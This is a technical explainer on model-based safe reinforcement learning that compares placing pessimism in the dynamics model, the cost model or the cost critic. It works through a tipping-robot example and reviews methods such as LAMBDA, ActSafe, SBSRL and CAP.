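# Where to place pessimism in model-based safe reinforcement learning: dynamics, cost model or cost critic

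## How a predicted cost is built and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks actions, to increase total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number at each step that marks events the designer wants to keep rare, such as collisions. In the model-based form, the agent also learns a simulator of its environment from recorded experience and tries out policies there, where collisions do no damage. The simulator always contains errors, so a policy with a low predicted cost may have a high cost in reality. Designers guard against this with pessimism, which means raising the predicted cost to leave room for error. Several learned parts contribute to that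 prediction, and the designer has to decide which of them to make pessimistic.

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a reward, a cost $c$, a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and a budget $d$. The agent maximizes expected total reward over policies $\pi$ while expected total cost stays within the budget:

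$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Because of the discount, a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as a cost now. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this discounted form. Other papers add up the cost of an episode without discounting. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) allowed its agent, LAMBDA, a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode in simulated robot navigation. In both forms the budget limits the average cost, so a policy that has zero cost in nineteen episodes out of twenty and a cost of 100 in the remaining one satisfies a budget of 5, because its expected cost is 5.

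### The truncated estimate

The real transition probabilities are unknown, so the agent has to estimate $J_c$ from learned parts. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A cost model predicts the cost of a single step. A cost critic estimates the total future cost from a given state onward. To evaluate a policy, the agent starts from a recorded state, lets the policy choose an action, takes the next state from the dynamics model, scores the step with the cost model, and repeats this for $H$ steps. Such a simulated sequence is a rollout. At its end the agent adds the critic's estimate for everything that would come later:

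$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^H\,\hat V_c(s_H)\Big]$$

Hats mark learned quantities ($\hat p$ is the dynamics model, $\hat c$ the cost model, and $\hat V_c$ the critic). The expectation is an average over many rollouts.

Rollouts are short because small errors in the predicted states accumulate and because long rollouts take more computing time. LAMBDA uses 15-step rollouts. Over 15 steps, the critic's estimate is weighted by $0.99^{15}$, about 0.86, at a discount of 0.99, and by about 0.93 at 0.995, the discount LAMBDA applies to costs. The critic can therefore strongly affect the predicted cost. Agents often blend estimates from several rollout lengths, so that the critic contributes at every step. LAMBDA and *SafeDreamer* (2023) both do this, and SafeDreamer's simulator provides a predicted cost and a predicted future cost with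 each simulated state.

Some agents have no cost critic. The planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) learns the dynamics and a binary cost model, then searches for action sequences with no predicted cost at any step of a fixed horizon. It ignores whatever happens after the horizon. When As and colleagues ran this planner on LAMBDA's own simulator, it did considerably worse than LAMBDA. They attributed this to short-sightedness, since the planner failed to find the goal when it was out of view.

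The critic learns by bootstrapping, meaning its training target for a state is the cost of the next few steps plus its own current estimate for the state after them. LAMBDA trains its critics on simulated sequences, so errors in the dynamics model and the cost model also pass into the critics.

### Splitting the error

Write $V_c(s)$ for the true expected future cost from state $s$. The gap between true and predicted cost then splits exactly into three terms:

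$$J_c-\hat J_c=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[c-\hat c\big]}_{\text{cost model}}+\underbrace{\gamma^{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[V_c(s_H)-\hat V_c(s_H)\big]}_{\text{critic}}$$

Here $\Delta(s,a)$ is the average of $V_c$ over the states that really follow $(s,a)$, minus its average over the states the dynamics model predicts. A positive term means the agent has underestimated the cost.

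The derivation of the split starts from the true process and replaces real transitions with simulated ones, one step at a time. Each replacement contributes one $\Delta$. The derivation then replaces the true step cost with the cost model and the true future cost with the critic. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the dynamics term with the real and simulated processes swapped, so it follows real trajectories and weights each transition error by the simulator's value function.

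Because the dynamics error is weighted by $V_c$, ordinary prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the dynamics term. Misplacing the robot by a metre adds nothing to this term if both positions are equally safe, but an error of a centimetre at the edge of a staircase can add a lot. The choice of $H$ also involves a trade-off between the terms. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analysed the same construction for reward and found that a longer rollout shrinks the weight on the critic's error by $\gamma^H$ but adds dynamics error with every step.

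Formal bounds on these terms exist but are a poor guide to their actual size. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in predicted reward using separate contributions from the dynamics model and the reward model, which corresponds to the cost model here. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error.

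### A robot that can tip over

Take a wheeled robot with a discount of 0.99, step costs between 0 and 1, and a budget of 5. For some policy, the learned parts predict no cost at all. In reality each step carries a 0.1 percent chance that the robot tips over, a move that the dynamics model lacks. A tipped robot never gets up. It is in an absorbing state, one with no way out, and pays a cost of 1 on every step from then on, worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$ in total. The true cost $V$ from an upright position satisfies

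$$V=0.99\times(0.001\times100+0.999\times V),\qquad V=\frac{0.099}{0.01099}\approx 9.0$$

The policy looks free and overshoots the budget by 4.

If the robot cannot tip over and the only flaw is a cost model that predicts 0.001 too little at every step, the total error is $0.001\times100=0.1$, which is small against a budget of 5. If the dynamics model instead misses a 0.001 chance of tipping over at each step, the error is ninety times larger, because the robot can tip on any step of an effective horizon of about 100 and each fall adds about 100 steps of cost. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in the standard bound, where value error from a wrong transition model grows with the square of the effective horizon. A tipping chance of about one in 1,900 per step is enough to use up the whole budget, whereas a uniform cost-model error would have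 to reach 0.05 per step.

The example is chosen to make the dynamics model's error large. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves an upper limit on the value error that a transition error of a given size can cause, and uses the same two-state construction, with reward in place of cost, to show that the limit can be reached. If the robot righted itself after a single step, missing the fall would cause an error of about 0.1. A cost model that scores a tipped robot as harmless also fails badly, underestimating the cost by the full 9.0 even when the dynamics model predicts every fall correctly. The uniform error of 0.001 does little harm because it is small everywhere.

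With 15-step rollouts, the outcome depends heavily on the critic:

| Flaw | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model lacks tipping; critic learned from its rollouts | 0 | 9.0 |
| Dynamics model lacks tipping; critic is exact | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Dynamics and cost models are exact; no critic | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| Robot cannot tip; cost model 0.001 too low at every step, critic consistent with it | 0.1 too low | – |

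With an exact critic, the predicted cost is over budget even though the dynamics model is wrong, but learning such a critic would in practice require real experience of falls. Without a critic, the predicted cost is within budget even if the dynamics and cost models are perfect, because nearly all of the expected cost comes after the fifteenth step. If the critic was trained in the flawed simulator, the predicted cost is 9.0 too low. The error split attributes about 1.3 of this to the dynamics model and 7.7 to the critic, although one omission in the dynamics model causes both errors.

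### Uncertainty, ensembles and calibration

An agent cannot compute these terms because they contain the true dynamics and cost, but it can estimate where its learned parts are likely to be wrong.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so only the epistemic kind shrinks as the agent collects more. Whether the robot tips over on a given step is aleatoric. The agent's uncertainty about the probability of tipping over is epistemic, and it can persist for a while, since after 1,000 real steps there is still a 37 percent probability that the robot has never fallen. Because the budget limits expected cost, a correct average over outcomes already accounts for aleatoric uncertainty. Pessimism is meant to address epistemic uncertainty, and a penalty that also responds to aleatoric uncertainty counts it twice.

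The common tool for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, several networks that learn the same prediction from differently resampled versions of the data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the version most used for dynamics, in which each network outputs a bell curve over next states. The width of the individual curves captures aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty. The networks converge where data is plentiful and tend to diverge elsewhere. This separation is easily lost during rollouts, because the usual procedure draws a network at random for each simulated step, which mixes the disagreement into the simulated randomness. On a one-dimensional random walk, this made the system look much more random than it was. Ensembles also take a lot of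 compute for large simulators. LAMBDA instead keeps a running summary of its network's weights during training and draws five plausible networks from that summary.

Disagreement has no natural scale, however. Networks may differ by 2 centimetres where the true error is 10. A calibrated model is one whose stated error bounds contain the truth as often as they claim to. Wendl and colleagues give a strict version for dynamics. Their model outputs a best prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$, and counts as plausible every dynamics function $f$ that satisfies

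$$|f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

The model is well calibrated if, for some multiplier $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics stay within these bounds at every state and action throughout learning. The safety guarantee depends on this condition. Nobody can verify it at every state and action for a neural network, so practitioners rescale $\sigma$ after training until the bounds fit held-out data. Fitting held-out data is a much weaker property, because that data comes from states and actions the agent has already visited, and a newly optimized policy may reach others.

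### Why low estimates do the most damage

Underestimating cost is normally the worse mistake for a designer who has set a budget, because it lets the agent accept a policy that exceeds that budget. Overestimating cost makes the agent reject a policy it could have used, which loses reward.

Overestimates and underestimates of cost also behave differently during training. A policy avoids actions with high estimated cost, so an overestimate rarely spreads. The policy favors actions with underestimated cost and good reward, and bootstrapping then copies the low value into the estimates of earlier states. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They compared critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found the estimates consistently too low in two standard algorithms.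 *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation in another. However, an agent that acts on an underestimate soon collects data that corrects it, though only after an accident, while an overestimate can persist indefinitely because the agent may never try the action. As and colleagues therefore warn that too much pessimism leaves the agent exploring too little. This is a reason to limit pessimism, but underestimates are still harmful.

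Even when cost estimates are unbiased, optimization can select policies whose costs are underestimated. Suppose the budget is 5, ten policies each have a true cost of 6, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each policy then has a 16 percent chance of appearing to cost less than 5, and the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. Any policy that passes has had its cost underestimated. Policy optimization compares far more than ten candidates. Frauenknecht and colleagues use the term model exploitation for the general phenomenon, in which the agent settles on behaviour that does well only because of errors in the simulator.

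A safety margin set on typical data does not fix this. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* with an example on the unit square. The true constraint is $u+v\le1$ and the learned one is $v\le1$, so the learned constraint is too lenient by exactly $u$. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90 percent of the points in the square and tightens the learned constraint to $v\le0.1$. An optimizer that favours large $u$ and $v$ then always returns $u=1$, $v=0.1$, which violates the true constraint. In their experiments, on problems such as designing water networks and operating reactors, a margin that covered about 90 percent of random inputs covered as few as 17 percent of the decisions the optimizer returned. These are one-off design problems without reinforcement learning, but a policy optimized against a predicted cost is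 selected in the same way.

Whether an error leads to a violation seems to depend on which component contains it. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving its workspace. When they added noise to the exact distances from the boundaries, the planner stayed well clear of both and never reached the goal. It also stalled when it used a constraint predictor trained on only half of the workspace. When they kept the distances exact and gave the planner's internal dynamics an 80 percent speed error, it reached the goal and broke the constraints in three of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, and the caution under noise is probably due in part to the planner's scoring rule, which judges a plan by its worst step, so one noisy reading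 can disqualify it. In a CMDP, which sums costs over steps, the same noise would largely average out. The dynamics result carries over more readily, because even a perfectly accurate cost function can miss violations when the planner applies it to states that the robot will not be in.

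## Planning against the worst plausible dynamics

A designer who distrusts the dynamics model can require a policy to stay within budget under every version of the dynamics that the data still allow, instead of under the best guess alone. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of plausible dynamics functions, those that stay within the error bounds $\beta\sigma$ of the best prediction $\mu$ at every state and action. Let $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ when the dynamics are $f$. The robust constraint is

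$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains the true dynamics, a policy's true cost cannot exceed its maximum cost over $\mathcal F$, so every policy that satisfies the constraint is within budget under the true dynamics. A well-calibrated model ensures that $\mathcal F$ contains the true dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$. For each dynamics function, $J_c$ still averages over the environment's randomness, so the constraint is pessimistic about epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. It does not account for errors in the cost model or the cost critic.

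The robot that can tip over shows how demanding the constraint is. Suppose the agent knows everything except the chance $p$ of tipping on each step. The expected cost is then

$$V(p)=\frac{99p}{0.01+0.99p}$$

This cost rises with $p$, so the worst plausible model is the one with the highest plausible $p$. After 1,000 steps without a fall, a 95 percent confidence bound still allows $p$ as high as 0.003, which gives a worst-case cost of 22.9 against a budget of 5. Even if the robot cannot tip, the agent needs about 5,600 steps without a fall before the worst-case cost drops to 5.

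Finding the maximum is easy here because only one number is unknown. In general, a dynamics function specifies a next state for every state and action, so a continuous environment has infinitely many unknowns. They also interact, because a deviation on the first step changes which states the robot reaches and which later deviations matter. A numerical search can stop at a model that is bad but not the worst. The agent would also have to repeat the search for every candidate policy, since the worst model for one policy may be harmless for another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem intractable.

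Practical methods therefore replace the maximum with something they can compute. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, uses a tractable upper bound. The methods below search only some of the plausible models, so their estimate is at or below the true maximum, and a poor search makes a policy look safer than it is.

### An adversary that picks the next state

One approach treats the choice of dynamics as a second reinforcement learning problem. It rewrites every plausible dynamics function as

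$$f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),\qquad -1\le\eta(s,a)\le 1$$

$\eta$ has one component for each dimension of the state. When every component is 0, the next state is the best prediction, and when a component is 1 or −1, the next state lies at the edge of the error bounds in that dimension. Since $\eta$ maps a state and an action to a bounded output, an algorithm can train it like a policy. It then acts as an adversary that picks the next state within the error bounds to make the total as bad as possible. As the agent collects data, $\sigma$ shrinks, and the adversary can move the next state less far from the prediction.

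Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) used this device to compute a pessimistic estimate of reward in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) applied it to cost in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*. Their adversary maximizes a policy's discounted total cost entirely in simulation, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it. They then train a backup policy against this adversary: the policy takes gradient steps that lower the cost, and the adversary takes steps that raise it.

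The backup policy ignores reward, so it serves only as a safeguard. A separate policy, trained for reward by any method, proposes an action at each real step. A filter then looks for the action closest to the proposal whose worst-case next state has an acceptable pessimistic cost under the backup policy. If the current state is already past the threshold, the backup policy takes over. The filter needs to search only one step ahead because training the adversary has already produced a pessimistic estimate of later costs.

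Curi and colleagues define safety more strictly than a CMDP does, requiring that, with high probability, the system avoid every unsafe state for a set number of steps. They tested the filter on a simulated aircraft whose pitch angle must never exceed zero and on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit. On the aircraft, only the filter avoided all violations. On Half-Cheetah, a planner called Safe-CEM also avoided them, but it earned less reward than the filter. They explained this difference between the tasks by noting that the robot can stop by doing nothing, while the aircraft needs a backup policy that has learned how to recover.

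The adversary can be far too pessimistic because it chooses a deviation separately at every state. The plausible set therefore includes dynamics that push the robot towards harm wherever it goes, even if no single physical cause, such as a slippery floor or a weak motor, would produce that pattern. Suppose the error bounds around the robot's next position are wide enough to include a tipped robot. The adversary then tips it on the first step, and the predicted cost is 99, compared with 22.9 under the worst plausible tipping probability and a true cost of 9.0.

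If the bounds are too narrow to include a tipped robot, the adversary cannot tip it and the predicted cost is 0. The bounds in these experiments came from the disagreement among five neural networks, so the calibration that the guarantee requires was an assumption. The guarantee also requires the adversary's training to find the worst case. A weak adversary gives too low an estimate of the maximum cost, and this error cannot be detected from the estimate alone.

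### LAMBDA and the highest of five samples

LAMBDA is pessimistic about cost without training an adversary. It samples five plausible sets of network weights from an approximate posterior, runs a rollout in each resulting model from the same recorded state with the same policy, and keeps the highest cost estimate. It also keeps the highest reward estimate, which may come from a different model, so it is optimistic about reward. Yarden As and colleagues expected the optimism to encourage exploration and the pessimism to keep it safe.

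Whether five models are enough depends on how many plausible models contain the danger. Suppose each sampled model has a 10 percent chance of containing the tipping move, at its true rate of 0.001 per step, and otherwise lacks it entirely. All five then miss it with probability $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. The chance falls quickly with more samples, but rarer dangers need far more of them:

| Sampled models | All miss a move that 10% of models contain | All miss a move that 1% of models contain |
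|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% |

When one of the five models contains the move, the five predicted costs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9.0. An agent that uses the maximum rejects the policy because 9.0 exceeds the budget of 5. The mean is only 1.8, so an agent that averages over the models accepts the policy despite its true cost of 9.0. If the robot could not actually tip over, using the maximum would make the agent reject a harmless policy because of one wrong model.

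LAMBDA draws new models at every update, which makes it less pessimistic. In this example, the maximum is 0 in 59 percent of updates and 9.0 in the rest, so it averages 3.7. The weight that training places on the constraint builds up over many small updates, so a policy whose average is within the budget could pass even though the danger shows up in 41 percent of updates. With eight models per update, the average would rise to 5.1, just over the budget.

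The figure of 9.0 also requires an estimate of later cost that fits the sampled model. If a 15-step rollout uses a shared critic that correctly assigns a cost of 100 to a tipped robot but zero future cost to every upright one, even the model that contains the tipping move predicts a cost of only about 1.4. LAMBDA trains one cost critic for all sampled models on the maxima, which lets the pessimism spread to later estimates but may also count it repeatedly.

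LAMBDA's maximum can also penalize aleatoric uncertainty. The published algorithm simulates one sequence per model, so the highest of the five estimates partly reflects random variation within rollouts. If all five models were identical and their rollout costs normally distributed, the maximum would still average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging many rollouts per model before taking the maximum would remove most of this effect.

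In 2022, As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel images from the robot's camera and trained for one or two million steps, depending on the task. Three model-free algorithms, which learn without a model of the environment, trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million for the walking robot. LAMBDA's final policies had average costs between 9.1 and 23.1, under the budget of 25 in every task. None of the three model-free algorithms stayed under the budget in all six.

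LAMBDA's lead in reward is less clear. On a scale where an unconstrained agent scores 1, LAMBDA averaged 1.53 and the best competitor, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), averaged 0.70, but this lead comes entirely from the walking robot. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, although CPO exceeded the cost budget on all of them.

LAMBDA was also unsafe while it learned. Its cost during training averaged 0.036 per step, or 36 per 1,000-step episode, and exceeded the budget in five of the six tasks. As et al. named safety during learning as an open problem.

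LAMBDA's policies were generally safer and earned more reward than those from a version that averaged over the five sampled models. The averaging version also failed to learn the button-pressing task. This comparison is weak evidence for pessimism, because averaging changed the reward estimate as well as the cost estimate. Losing the optimism about reward could by itself explain the failure on button-pressing.

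LAMBDA failed on the box-pushing task PointPush1, scoring 0.20 against 1.61 for CPO. Pessimism had little to do with this, since a version of LAMBDA without any cost constraint failed too. The box hid the goal from the camera while the robot pushed it, whereas the competing methods used a simulated distance sensor that can detect the goal through objects. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task within budget.

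### ActSafe and safety during learning

A guarantee that holds during learning needs a safe starting point, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot rule out any disaster. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from a set of policies already known to be safe and expand it. A new policy $\pi$ may join if the set already contains some policy $\pi'$ with

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}J_c(\pi',f)+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

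where $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper limit on how much the cost can rise when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. In each episode, ActSafe runs the policy in the safe set that leads through the most uncertain states. The resulting data shrink the error bounds, the worst-case costs fall, and more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes the agent starts to pursue reward.

The proof shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs is within budget. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth in a specific mathematical sense and that a Gaussian process models them. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from nearby data points and gives a standard deviation with each prediction. Under the smoothness assumption, its error bounds are provably well calibrated, unlike those of a neural network.

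The working version of ActSafe has no such proof, because tracking the safe set is impractical in continuous environments. It imposes the robust constraint directly and approximates the maximum. For each candidate sequence of actions, it simulates several trajectories, draws each next state at random according to the model's uncertainty, and keeps the highest cost. Because the draws are independent from step to step, the simulated errors partly cancel, while a real modelling error persists. If errors add up, 100 independent errors of size $\sigma$ typically total about $10\sigma$, but a constant error of size $\sigma$ totals $100\sigma$ over 100 steps. The highest simulated cost can therefore be far below the true worst case.

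ActSafe incurred no cost while learning two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, whereas a version that planned with the mean prediction did incur cost. But ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe alternatives, which As and colleagues attribute to pessimism.

For camera-based Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe replaces the maximum with an uncertainty penalty on the cost. On these tasks, it had far lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly less reward, after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because ActSafe also uses a different optimizer, designed to keep every intermediate policy within the constraint. When As and colleagues gave ActSafe the type of optimizer that LAMBDA uses, it no longer stayed within the cost budget throughout learning.

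### Constraining every sampled model at once

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, is the most recent of these methods and the only one with a safety proof for a finite set of sampled models. It draws $M$ dynamics functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode it clips them to the current error bounds, which can only bring them closer to the true dynamics if the bounds are correct. A policy must then satisfy

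$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

The policy must satisfy the cost constraint under every sampled dynamics function, so the highest of the $M$ costs must stay below a budget reduced slightly by a margin $\Delta_\zeta$. The proof needs only one of the sampled functions to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics at every state and action. The margin is large enough to cover the difference in cost between that function and the true dynamics. The agent does not need to identify that function, because the policy satisfies the constraint under all of them.

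The number of samples follows from the same arithmetic as in the tipping example. Let $q$ be a lower limit on the probability that a single draw is close enough. All $M$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-q)^M$, so keeping that below $\delta$ requires

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)},\qquad q=\exp\!\Big(-d_x\big(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, and $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the designer's initial guess. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ measures how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere, and it grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $q=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 29 samples are enough.

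In realistic problems $q$ is much smaller, because it shrinks exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If $B$ and $\phi(\zeta)$ are both 1, a two-dimensional state requires 59 samples and a seven-dimensional state about 109,000. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and find that far fewer samples work in practice.

The remaining tightening of the budget is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

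where $T$ is the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest possible cost of a step, and $\sigma_w$ the size of the environment's noise. The square appears because an error can occur on any of the $T$ steps and can change the cost of up to $T$ later steps. Dividing by the noise makes sense because a small prediction error hardly matters when random noise already moves the next state by more than that.

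A larger $\zeta$ reduces the number of samples needed but increases the margin. With 100-step episodes, a two-dimensional state, a maximum step cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin down to 1 requires a sampled function within 0.000007 of the true dynamics everywhere. For common choices of Gaussian process, this would take far more samples than any computer could handle. The theorem shows that sampling can work in principle, but it does not guarantee that the 30 samples Vignola and colleagues use in their Gaussian-process experiments are enough.

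With those 30 samples, SBSRL stayed within budget at every iteration on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, across five random seeds. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. In these main experiments, SBSRL used ActSafe's step-by-step sampling instead of the fixed functions that the proof requires. In a separate test, fixed functions from the initial Gaussian process also caused no violations, but functions redrawn after each episode caused very small violations on the cart-pole task.

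Vignola and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including ActSafe and SOOPER, tighten the constraint too much. Their direct evidence is that SBSRL stayed safe with smaller margins than ActSafe required, using the same number of samples. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, but that result is not evidence about tightening, because Vignola and colleagues kept ActSafe's sampling method to isolate the effect of a change in exploration. SBSRL requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states instead of devoting whole episodes to exploration. The claim about tightening is plausible for small control tasks, where 30 samples cover much of what could go wrong. A smaller margin is riskier when the samples might all miss a rare danger.

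For larger problems, SBSRL replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks, which has no safety guarantee. Each network produces its own complete rollouts, so an error in one network persists from step to step. The cost critic takes the network's index as an input and learns a separate future cost for each network. In the tipping example, this lets the one model that contains the move predict the full 9.0 instead of 1.4.

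Vignola and colleagues tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a race car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. After offline training on recorded data in each run, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. A version that averaged the critic's five predictions earned similar reward but did not consistently satisfy the constraints. On the cart-pole task, an ensemble of five was enough for safety. Larger ensembles stayed further below the budget and earned slightly less reward, as expected, since adding a model can raise the maximum but never lower it.

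The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. The agent first learned from 25,000 real transitions recorded under a safe but suboptimal policy, then trained on the car for 75 episodes. It earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within budget throughout, while the version that averaged over the ensemble had higher costs during training. There were only three runs, but unlike LAMBDA's comparison with averaging, this comparison changed only how the agent combined the cost estimates, so it is better evidence that the pessimism itself reduced the cost.

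## Adding dynamics uncertainty to the cost of each step

Searching for the worst plausible dynamics is expensive, and a cheaper form of dynamics pessimism avoids the search. The agent runs its rollouts in the best-guess dynamics model and adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each simulated step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The term $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the next-state prediction might be, and the weight $\lambda$ converts that estimate into units of cost. The agent then treats $\tilde c$ as the real cost and keeps its expected total within the budget. Any algorithm that solves an ordinary CMDP can do this without modification.

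Although the penalty is added to the step cost, it accounts for cost that may come later, in states that the simulator fails to predict. It does not allow for errors in the cost model. For example, driving through a doorway may have a cost of exactly 0, and the agent may know this for certain, but the step still carries a large penalty if the agent cannot predict where the robot will end up.

### From prediction error to penalty

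Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the penalty must be to guarantee safety. Their method is called CAP. The derivation starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that expresses the gap between a policy's true and simulated cost through the errors of single transitions. It is the dynamics term of the error split, with rollouts that never end and a cost function that the agent knows, so that no cost-model or critic term remains:

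$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

As before, $\Delta(s,a)$ is the amount by which a wrong next-state prediction understates the true future cost $V_c$. The states $s_t$ come from the simulator, so the agent can generate as many as it likes. But the agent cannot compute $\Delta$, because it knows neither the true dynamics nor $V_c$.

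CAP therefore replaces $\Delta$ with an upper limit. If step costs lie between 0 and 1, then $V_c$ lies between 0 and $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states:

$$D(s,a)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

This is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions. Moving a share $D$ of the probability from one set of states to another can change the average of $V_c$ by at most $V_{\max}D$, so $\Delta\le V_{\max}D$. If the agent has an estimate $u$ that is never smaller than $D$, substituting it into the lemma gives

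$$J_c(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_{\max}\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is thus $\gamma V_{\max}$. $V_{\max}$ is the most that a wrong next state can add to the cumulative cost, and $\gamma$ discounts this amount because it starts to accrue one step later. Every policy whose penalized cost is within the budget also has a true cost within the budget.

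For a tabular problem, one with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, the agent can obtain a valid $u$ by counting. If it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, CAP sets

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this exceeds the true error at every state and action simultaneously, and any policy that satisfies the penalized constraint is safe. To cover all policies during a training run of $K$ episodes, the agent replaces $4|S||A|$ with $4K|S||A|$. Because $K$ is inside a logarithm, $u$ grows slowly with the number of episodes. For the problem sizes below, covering 30 episodes raises $u$ by 16 percent.

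### How loose the bound is

In the example of the robot that can tip over, the dynamics model gives tipping a probability of 0, but the true probability is 0.001 per step, so $D=0.001$. If the agent knew the size of this error exactly, it would add $0.99\times100\times0.001=0.099$ to the cost of each step, or 9.9 in total. The true cost is 9.0, so the bound is quite tight here. It is slightly too high because the penalty counts a fall as adding 100, when a fall adds only 91 to the expected cost of 9.0 that the robot already has while upright.

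The bound is tight only because a tipped robot has the highest possible future cost. Suppose instead that the state missing from the model has a total future cost of 5, perhaps because the robot gets wedged against a wall and soon frees itself. The true cost of the policy is then 0.45, far below the budget of 5. The penalty is still 9.9 because $V_{\max}$ does not depend on which state is missing, so the agent rejects a safe policy.

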